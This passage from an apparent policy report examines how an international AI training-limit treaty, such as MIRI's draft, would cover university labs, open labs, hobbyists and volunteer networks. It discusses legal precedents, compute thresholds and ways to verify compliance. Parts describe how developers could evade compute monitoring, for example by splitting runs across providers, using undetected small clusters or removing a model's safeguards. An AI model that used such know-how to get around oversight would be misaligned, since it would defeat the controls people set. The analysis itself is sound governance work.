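so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could then produce what takes 10²⁶ today. In four years, a run the size of Marin's could do it. The rate might well change, but if small developers did become that capable, the regulator could respond only by exempting more of them or by asking Congress for a new law.

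Critics say a rival draft from Anthropic would cover too many companies. After Politico published the leaked draft in October 2026, White House adviser David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces Sacks's post and gives the draft's compute threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

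Since even Apertus falls short of that threshold, the objection is about what small developers could train in the future. It is plausible, because an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would take about 6.9 million hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to $14 million, which plenty of startups could raise. Crossing 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much. But these costs also give a government that has signed a training limit a reason to want the lower threshold. If its law covers only the richest companies, it has no authority over developers one funding round below them, and it may not know who they are.

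Both proposals would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says a third federal draft could do the same. If any of them passed, states would have less room to fill the gaps.

### Bernstein and the freedom to publish code

Congress could lower a threshold or redefine a word whenever it had the votes, but the First Amendment makes it harder to restrict what developers publish. The case that open-source developers usually cite began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export it. Under later versions of the rules, posting encryption code on the internet where foreigners could download it counted as an export.

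Bernstein sued and won, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the judgment two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run. Cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code can also control a machine, but the majority replied that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it is also useful.

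The encryption export rules were therefore a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts presume that such requirements are unconstitutional. A licensing scheme may survive if officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court can promptly review a refusal, and the government has to justify the restraint. The export rules let officials refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no firm final deadline and no judicial review.

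This opinion is no longer law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it less than five months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then said it would change the rules before the rehearing took place. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government allowed exemptions for publicly available encryption code in January 2000, and a court ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

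Other courts have accepted that code can be speech but still allowed restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a different appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment case for protecting weights is weaker. Nobody writes them, and a person who opened the file would learn almost nothing from the billions of numbers in it. In that respect they are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Ninth Circuit expressly left object code undecided, although the trial judge had protected it, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The article argues that Bernstein's reasoning gives nobody a general right to distribute weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and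 Nikolich, 2026) also argues against First Amendment protection for them. Another Lawfare article is more cautious and warns lawmakers that AI rules could fail in court unless they specify precisely which part of a system they regulate.

Bernstein won partly because many cryptographers testified that they exchanged ideas in source code, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. An open lab could try to gather similar evidence about model weights. For example, Marin's intermediate copies let other researchers study how a model changes as it learns. That seems a respectable argument for a scientific release, but it would be less persuasive coming from someone who had removed a model's safeguards and posted the result.

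Even if courts treated weights as speech, a government could argue that a particular release endangered national security. The Ninth Circuit noted that a prior restraint may be lawful when publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That standard would be hard to meet for a general-purpose model, since the harm depends on what a later user does with it.

How much this matters to a treaty depends on what the treaty restricts. A cap on training compute limits what people do with machines, whether or not they publish anything. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the encryption rules from building permits, which pose little danger of censorship even when a newspaper needs one for a new printing plant. A compute cap looks more like a building permit. It is less clear that the government could require a license to release weights. A ban on publishing training code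 or data recipes would most resemble the rules the court struck down, and small labs learn how to build their next model from those publications. The United States could therefore have clear power to stop a large training run in an American data center but much less power to stop an American from publishing instructions that someone abroad could follow.

Careful procedure would improve a law's chances of surviving a court challenge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire after fixed periods, and the Secretary has to justify them at an expedited hearing, with review in federal court afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this would make dangerous models very hard to stop. The criticism is especially strong for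 open weights, because a developer could upload them while the government was still preparing its case. Yet judges have sometimes required officials to go to court before suppressing speech.

### Software that nobody owns

The closest precedent for an AI project without an owner is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service on the Ethereum network. It pools users' deposits and lets them withdraw the money to new accounts, which hides who paid whom. The service runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the network that act automatically when someone sends them a request. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change or delete at least twenty of these programs, through a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

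Two years later, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. TREA* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The 1977 sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Because nobody could keep anyone out of Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, the court concluded that they weren't property.

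The judges suggested that Congress might update the law, which could close the legal gap. A practical gap would remain, because Congress could make it a crime for Americans to use such software but couldn't switch the software off. The programs had kept running under sanctions, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their funds.

A training network would be easier to disrupt than Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, because it needs powerful machines working for weeks and somebody owns each of them. Even Covenant-72B, which paid its participants through a blockchain, depended on a commercial storage service. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the unchangeable programs from others that Tornado Cash's developers could still disconnect. If a training network made its payment program unchangeable, the Treasury might be unable to sanction it under the 1977 law, but could still pursue the foreign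 company or person running the project.

Like Tornado Cash's programs, published weights can't be withdrawn by anyone, but the ruling may not protect them from sanctions. The court observed that patents and copyrights are property even though they are intangible, and a company that publishes weights under a license usually claims some rights in them. A Chinese company's open model might therefore count as property, even though Tornado Cash's programs did not.

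### Prosecuting the developers

Prosecutors could charge the developers of Tornado Cash without owning or controlling its software themselves. Dutch authorities arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in 2024. The United States charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors could seek a second trial on those. Semenov, a Russian national, did not stand trial with Storm.

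The operator of a similar service has done no better on appeal. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to it reliable enough. That case was simpler because Sterlingov operated the service and hadn't handed it over to code that no one could change.

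A state can therefore punish people even when it can't stop their code. The threat of punishment would probably deter a programmer who can be identified and who lives and works in a country that enforces the treaty. But a legislature would first have to create the offense and decide whether it covered everyone who lent a computer or only the organizers. Running an unlicensed money-transmitting business was already a crime when Storm helped build Tornado Cash, whereas no comparable American statute requires a license to train a model or publish its weights.

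Prosecutors also have to identify someone. The Fifth Circuit noted that cryptocurrency accounts are pseudonymous, but that anyone who links one to a person may be able to trace that person's other payments on the public record. A network that pays its participants in cryptocurrency leaves such a record, but a hobbyist fine-tuning a model at home doesn't.

Prosecution is also slow. Storm's trial took place five years after the developers gave up control of the programs, which were still running. If a limit is meant to keep a dangerous model from existing, a conviction years later helps only by discouraging later developers.

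### Gaps in statutes, constitutions and jurisdiction

All three governments could close most of the statutory gaps, some more easily than others. The White House can rewrite a voluntary framework by itself, but compulsory testing would probably need Congress. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, but removing the research exemption would take a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member governments. The agencies that issued China's 2023 measures can revise them without new legislation.

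The United States, the EU and China face different constitutional limits on restricting AI releases. American judges can strike down an act of Congress, and they are especially suspicious of laws that require a license to publish. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and scientific research, but the law may restrict both where necessary and proportionate, so a European court would weigh the danger of a release against the burden on the developer. The EU's treaties also leave national security to the member states, so an AI agreement written as a security measure might need action from twenty-seven governments. China's constitution also mentions freedom of speech and of scientific research, but its courts don't strike down national laws. The more important constraint is the government's own policy, which for now includes encouraging open source.

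A government with fewer constitutional limits can pass a broad ban more easily, but it still has to find the people who fine-tune models at home. Constitutional limits also don't explain why projects such as Marin and Apertus have so few legal duties today. A government could extend training rules to both without much constitutional difficulty, because it would be regulating large computers with known owners.

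Borders are the hardest limit to overcome through legislation. The AI Act applies to foreign developers who put models on the EU market, and the FRONTIER Act would apply to entities operating in foreign commerce. But enforcing either law against someone abroad usually requires the host country's help. A government can block a foreign project's website without that help, as China often does, but people can get around the block or share the files directly.

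## Where an agreement could draw the line on coverage

Legislators can close gaps like these only after governments have decided which developers an agreement should cover. No state can guarantee compliance if the agreement covers people who fine-tune capable models at home, but if it covers only the richest companies, open labs can keep working toward the capabilities it was meant to prevent.

Negotiators could define coverage by training compute, hardware, measured capability, the developer's size or the type of research. The table's compute and hardware limits come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligent AI. The table's other limits are assumed, with the capability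 limit near today's best open-weight models and the size limit like those in current American laws and bills.

| What decides coverage | University and public labs | Nonprofit open labs | Hobbyists | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Apertus, few others | Marin's latest model | None | None so far |
| Hardware (16 H100-equivalents) | Most shared AI clusters | Any large run | Almost none | The larger ones |
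| Measured capability | None so far | None so far | Anyone improving a top open-weight model | None so far |
| Revenue or spending | None | None | None | None |
| Type of research | Groups that study training methods | Nearly all | The few who invent methods | Those that develop decentralized training |

Compute is the cheapest of these for a developer to check. A small lab can use the usual formula to find out before a run starts, at almost no expense, whether the limit applies. A lab whose planned run exceeds the limit has to train a smaller model or abandon the project.

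But compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that trains models itself, points out that cleaner data, better post-training and new designs also make models more capable. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion, so the usual formula gives

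Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped the worse model and allowed the better one, though they were released only seven months apart. Governments can partly fix this by setting different limits for different fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but 10²³ for those trained on biological sequences. A lower limit like that could cover a university biology group that no general limit would.

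A hardware limit applies to whoever owns the machines. CoreWeave hosts Marin's chips, so it could do most of the registering for Marin, but a university with its own cluster would have to register it and admit inspectors. A single project on Stanford's Marlowe cluster got 192 H100s, twelve times the MIRI limit of 16. Because the limit is based on the number of chips, whatever their use, it would also cover an AI cluster that only chemists use. Most hobbyists would be below the limit, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

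Measured capability is closest to what governments worry about, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, which is why the MIRI draft uses compute instead. A capability limit therefore works better for releases than for training. It hardly works for hobbyists, because by the time a test shows that a fine-tuned model is too capable, its maker already has a copy. Testing also takes money and expertise that a three-person project may not have.

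OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Developers can forecast this number, as Marin did. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 illustrates the first objection. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and therefore the same pretraining loss, but is much better at hacking.

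A size limit is meant to spare small developers, so it places no burden on them, but it also leaves what they build uncovered. Restrictions on research, by contrast, can cover even a graduate student with one good idea and no chips. They burden open labs the most, because publishing methods is much of what those labs do.

Governments can also combine these measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed using compute to choose which models need outside testing. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that did badly. Universities and hobbyists below the compute line would avoid the cost of testing, but so would anyone who fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model.

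### How the MIRI limits fit together

Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last for decades, led by the United States and China. Their main rule bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between those limits, a developer would have to hand over its code and data before starting, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. In their commentary, the drafters describe this middle band as needing "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the text of the article on a point that matters greatly to universities.

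A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, including fine-tuning. The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Otherwise a developer could download an open-weight model, continue its pretraining with nearly 10²⁴ FLOP, and get a much stronger model than the same compute could produce from scratch. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models above the main limit already existed in mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the open-weight ones and aim only to prevent large modifications.

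The hardware rule makes these limits enforceable. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A cluster exactly at that size can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at its peak, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ at 40 percent utilization:

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues get a shorter time because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed.

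| Limit | Time at 40%, 16-bit | Time at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: reporting starts | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: post-training ban | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: training ban | 5 years | 2 years |

Some recent models use 8-bit training, so two years is the safer assumption. Either way, the owner of an undeclared cluster could soon reach the level that requires a report but would take much longer to reach the level that is banned. The post-training limit is less secure, since an undetected cluster could exceed it within months.

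Several small clusters working together would weaken all of this. Twenty clusters at the registration threshold could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at the slower rate, if communicating over the internet didn't slow them down. The draft deals with this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, are connected by fast links, or work on a task together. A network of strangers' machines therefore counts as a single cluster once it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in total. Since the draft also requires every such cluster to be in a declared facility, a network that size spread across people's homes couldn't legally operate.

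The draft would ban Marin's latest run, which used two and a half times the permitted compute, and Apertus, which used about six times. With the inspectors' permission, Marin could train the same design on 7 trillion tokens instead of 18. Covenant-72B used less than half the permitted compute, but each participant was expected to have eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s by Nvidia's rating, so every participant would have needed to declare a facility. The Pluralis-8B network, equivalent to about 22 H100s, would also have exceeded the hardware limit. CrowdGPT could go ahead if its volunteers' machines stayed below that limit, since training on even a trillion tokens would take less than 10²² FLOP.

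Hobbyists could keep fine-tuning models under the draft, because a three-hour job on a gaming card uses about a twenty-thousandth of the compute at which reporting begins. A state could therefore guarantee compliance much more easily than the draft's reputation for strictness suggests, since it wouldn't have to control what people do on one or two graphics cards. But someone could also remove a model's safeguards, or train it on dangerous material, without breaking any of the compute limits.

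The research rules cover much more. They restrict better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and decentralized training that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored sites. An international technical body would classify this work as either banned or controlled, and controlled work could continue under supervision. States couldn't fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Much of what Marin and Pluralis release could plausibly fall into either category.

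Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They also cite precedents, including the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court. His case also shows how much trouble the US government might have applying such a ban.

### Are the limits too low?

Limits based on the largest training runs would be much looser than MIRI's. When the draft came out, those runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and none of the resulting models had caused a catastrophe. At 50 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years for a run that size. Even if training became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years. By this reasoning, the draft gives up a great deal of harmless work, including every model the size of Marin's, to prevent a catastrophe that clusters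 of a few dozen chips could hardly cause.

The MIRI draft sets its ban at a level five hundred times lower than the largest existing training run, where MIRI expects models to be safe with the methods of 2025. Most of the disagreement about cluster size follows from that choice. MIRI wants a wide margin because nobody knows where the danger begins. A halt also has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

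The drafters also point out that arms agreements have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand warheads each. These precedents show that states will sometimes accept such cuts, but not that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right number, and the drafters describe their figures as guesses that need more study.

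This argument is more convincing to those who think a catastrophe is likely. A government that fears extinction from a single mistake has reason to accept a limit that looks too low. One worried mainly about AI-assisted hacking would gain little from such a limit, because the open-weight models that already help hackers would remain available. But the margin also gives the agreement more time before better training methods make the limit obsolete.

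### How a fixed limit loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The estimate that MIRI relies on is a threefold improvement each year:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3^*t*

If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ after 4.2 years. The law article that proposed thresholds as a first filter cited a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every nine months, at which the same change takes five years. At the threefold rate, MIRI's margin between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP would last a little under six years, which is short for a halt meant to last decades.

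An agreement could respond by cutting its limits to a third every year, but the hardware limit would have to fall too. It would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and just over half after three. Between the fourth and fifth years it would reach the power of a good gaming card. The state would then have to monitor ordinary households, and its guarantee would fail for the same reason a guarantee about fine-tuning fails now.

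This is why the MIRI drafters want to restrict research, though they say they aren't excited about doing so. If nobody improves the methods, training with 10²⁴ FLOP will keep producing models of about the same capability. Steady progress would at least give governments some warning, but a sudden advance might not. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold on its own, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. However, a state would find it harder to verify a research ban than to count chips, because it would have to find out what people are thinking about.

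The threefold rate may overstate how quickly the developers who are hardest to control benefit from efficiency gains. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. The volunteer network that trained Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 43% less. A threefold yearly improvement would have cut the requirement about nineteenfold over the two years and eight months between the releases. This is only one loosely controlled comparison, but it suggests that a volunteer network gets the best labs' efficiency gains late or only in part. A developer who starts from an open-weight model gets most of them immediately.

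Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, made the best-known case that erosion defeats compute thresholds altogether. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which Ball wrote for Hyperdimensional soon after the veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024, argues that a fixed threshold covers more startups as compute gets cheaper, so lawmakers have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a higher threshold misses small models that can do what large ones used to do. Ball gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched GPT-4 on some important tests 18 months after it appeared.

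Ball added two newer problems. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by spending more time on each question, which training compute doesn't include, and it probably fell outside SB 1047 even though the bill was meant to cover the next generation of models. Developers could also divide a run among several data centers. If a rule requires cloud companies to identify only customers who rent enough chips for a very large run, a developer could avoid being identified by renting a quarter of the chips from each of four companies.

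The dilemma is a strong objection to a national law that imposes paperwork, which is what Ball was mostly discussing. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models. Such a treaty should cover any dangerous model a startup can afford, so there is no reason to raise the limit merely to spare startups. The second half of the dilemma still applies, and is a reason to lower the limit. The MIRI definition counts the parts of a divided run together, but only if someone discovers that they belong together. Ball thought training was unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, but the later Pluralis run partly does.

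Whether a limit can be lowered depends on who controls it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the limit could only be raised. The head of MIRI's proposed technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated limit in place, perhaps because its own companies were training just below it.

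### Pacing only the leaders

Amodei, by contrast, told the investor Gavin Baker on X that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing AI is to slow the very best models while "not constraining those who are catching up". That would hurt the leading labs' business and help their challengers, including open-weight developers.

All four kinds of small developer would be free to continue, with no downside until one of them caught up with the frontier. A state could also guarantee compliance fairly easily, since its promise would cover only a handful of large companies. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, so a longer slowdown would give Moonshot or Z.ai time to reach the frontier and publish their models.

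That matters less if the slowdown is short. One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though the estimate is quite uncertain. Even the shortest estimates of the open models' lag are at least that long.

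Amodei hopes for more than two months, however. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first essay in the series, argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer. It would be hard to leave the followers alone for that long. Amodei calls first for outside evaluators inside the frontier companies, then for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally for an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. The followers could end up covered after all, but only if their governments agreed.

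The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It estimates that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would take perhaps a couple of years. A delay of a few months can therefore leave most developers out, but a halt lasting decades has to include everyone from the start. Much of the dispute over coverage comes from disagreement about how long the slowdown needs to be.

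In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and cites the MIRI draft as one example of the international deal that might be needed.

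Amodei and Lifland also prefer different measures. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety improvements, and Lifland would cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A research cap would limit the big companies, which run the most experiments. A capability rule could eventually apply to an open lab too, if its model became capable enough, even if the lab had used very little compute.

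### What nuclear inspectors tolerate

Nuclear agreements have dealt with small holders for half a century. Hospitals, universities and factories use small amounts of nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert it to weapons, can't track every gram. The agency plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

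Inspectors aim for a good chance of noticing if that much goes missing, within about a month for the material easiest to turn into a weapon. The quantity guides how hard they look, but a state that diverts even one kilogram to a bomb program still breaks its agreement. An AI agreement could likewise ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with inspections designed to be sure of catching runs several times larger, so that one missed run just above the limit wouldn't discredit the whole system.

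The small quantities protocol goes further and relaxes the inspections themselves. The IAEA introduced it in the early 1970s for states that had very little nuclear material (for example, less than a kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium) and kept none of it in a nuclear facility. The original version suspended most of the usual requirements, including routine inspections and the opening list of a state's material, so the IAEA largely had to take a state's word that it qualified.

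In 2005 the IAEA's governing board decided this was a weakness and tightened the terms. A state with a nuclear facility, or plans for one, no longer qualifies. States that still qualify must report what nuclear material they have, tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build a facility, and let inspectors in. But the new terms applied to a state that already had a protocol only if it agreed to them, and some still hadn't nearly twenty years later. Saudi Arabia obtained the old version a few months before the board acted and kept it while building its first research reactor. It gave the protocol up only at the end of 2024.

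A similar protocol could suit countries with hardly any AI chips, which are the most likely to be able to honestly guarantee compliance. Given the experience of 2005, it would make sense to ask them from the start for a list of their larger clusters, early notice of any new data center, and access for inspectors. These countries would still avoid most of the expense of the full system. The protocol wouldn't cover their citizens who rent chips abroad, so the countries hosting the chips would have to deal with those users.

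The comparison is weakest on how long a limit stays valid. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, although critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could manage with about one kilogram. The IAEA has kept its figure of eight kilograms, about eight times as much. If AI training really becomes three times as efficient every year, a compute limit would also be eight times too high in less than two years.

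## How verification could find and classify small projects

A rule about clusters of more than 16 H100s is useful only if someone can find clusters just above that size. Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with far larger clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It proposes security features inside the chips and monitoring devices beside them, but inspectors can't use either until somebody has declared or discovered the chips.

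Privacy is part of the reason for setting the floor so high. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a government that wanted to check on tens of H100s would also have to check that nobody had assembled a hundred gaming cards. At that ratio, the 16 H100s in the MIRI draft equal about 48 gaming cards, which a big gaming café might own.

### Why satellites and power meters miss small sites

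Seen from above, a large data center differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This conclusion rests mostly on one test of a program that looks for data centers. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, including a small university cluster. Four sites is a tiny sample, but the result is physically plausible because a site with 1,000 H100s can have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

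Marin's cluster, at about 1.3 megawatts, is roughly an eighth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Sixteen H100s would draw around 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. An agency could investigate a thousand large sites one by one. At 100 kilowatts, it would also have to rule out millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity bills.

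Routine inspections don't find small projects, because inspectors need an address to visit. Even with addresses, a team that visited 50 sites a year would take 400 years to inspect 20,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart judge that training spread over many small sites could exceed proposed limits, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reaches the same conclusion.

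### Following the chips and the money

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of buildings. Fewer than twenty factories can make advanced AI chips, and a single company makes the machines that print their finest features. A registry would record each chip when it left the factory and each time it changed hands, and inspectors could check that it was where its owner said. Future chips might confirm their location by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each answer shows roughly how far away the chip is. This method would give only an approximate location, and it requires chips that their owners can't tamper with.

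If every new chip goes into the registry, inspectors have to search for unregistered ones only once, when the agreement begins. That search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those missing chips, 5 percent of the total, would still matter because an illegal cluster under the MIRI draft needs only 17.

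A registry of data-center chips would intrude relatively little on privacy, because companies and universities would have to disclose how much hardware they own but not what they compute on it. Extending the registry to gaming cards would bring in millions of households, most of which use the cards for games. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of everyone's computers. His argument is persuasive for gaming cards but less so for an H100, which costs around $30,000 and comes from one of a few factories.

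Even a complete registry would miss most research on training methods. Aaron Scher, who led the drafting of the MIRI treaty, cites an estimate that around half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A state could therefore account for every registered chip and still not know whether its graduate students were obeying a research ban.

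Rented chips raise a different problem because the registry lists the cloud company, not the customer. Each provider knows how much each of its customers rents, but a developer may use several providers, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard to detect unless the providers share information. Sharing it could expose customers' research plans to competitors or foreign officials.

Governments could also make small owners of chips easier to find by offering them benefits. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers, or cheap access to public machines so that they don't need their own. Nobody would have to search laboratories, but academics would then depend on the data center's operator, and perhaps on the government behind it, for permission to run unusual experiments.

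Financial investigators might notice a project that the registry missed. At $2 per H100 per hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which leaves an invoice and a payment to look for. Scher suggests looking for payments for chip rentals and for signs of hiring. Gifts complicate the search because the recipient's own accounts, such as Marin's, might not show any purchase of computing power, although the donor's or CoreWeave's should. Baker and colleagues treat audits as only a supplement because people can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when an accountant can report it.

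An investigator who already suspects a laboratory can request only that laboratory's records. If there is no suspect, banks would have to screen many people's payments to find a few unusual ones, and donors might stop supporting a legitimate open lab if every large gift brought questions. Neither approach would find a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a graphics card bought years ago for games, because the only new expense is a few hours of electricity.

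### Open projects are easy to find

Developers who want help from strangers have to publicize their network. CrowdGPT posted its plans and its starting weights for anyone to download, and Marin published a live chart of its training. Covenant-72B's developers released enough about their settings for an outsider to estimate the network's speed. An agency could use information like this to forecast when a project would break a limit.

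If the agency noticed a network like Covenant's in the first week, it could follow the run for months, revise the forecast as people joined or left, and contact whoever ran the coordinating software. This would take few resources and no secret intelligence. But it wouldn't help the agency stop participants abroad or anyone who had already copied the project's files.

An agency could find some unannounced projects by searching public model repositories such as Hugging Face. The size of a model's files shows roughly how many parameters it has, so the agency could quickly set aside the great majority of uploads as too small to matter. It couldn't calculate training compute from the files, because they don't show how many tokens the developer used. Apertus, for instance, took more compute than Marin's much larger model. The agency would have to trust the developer's description or ask for training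 records.

Testing a model could help check whether its developer reported its compute accurately. If the model performs much better than the reported compute would suggest, the developer may have used more compute than it reported, found a better method, or trained the model on a stronger model's answers. Scher includes such tests among 28 possible mechanisms, but notes that researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it. An odd result would therefore justify further questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

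Repositories are also the most practical place to look for hobbyists, since many hobbyists upload what they make and name the model they started from. But searching repositories finds only people who publish, and only after others can download their work. It would miss someone who removes a model's safeguards and keeps the copy private.

Reading public pages invades little privacy and has a precedent in the IAEA, which collects and analyzes scientific literature to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But it could harm research more than it first appears. If publishing a training log can lead to an investigation, developers have a reason to stop publishing logs. Other researchers would then lose information they use to check and improve models, and the verification agency would lose its easiest source.

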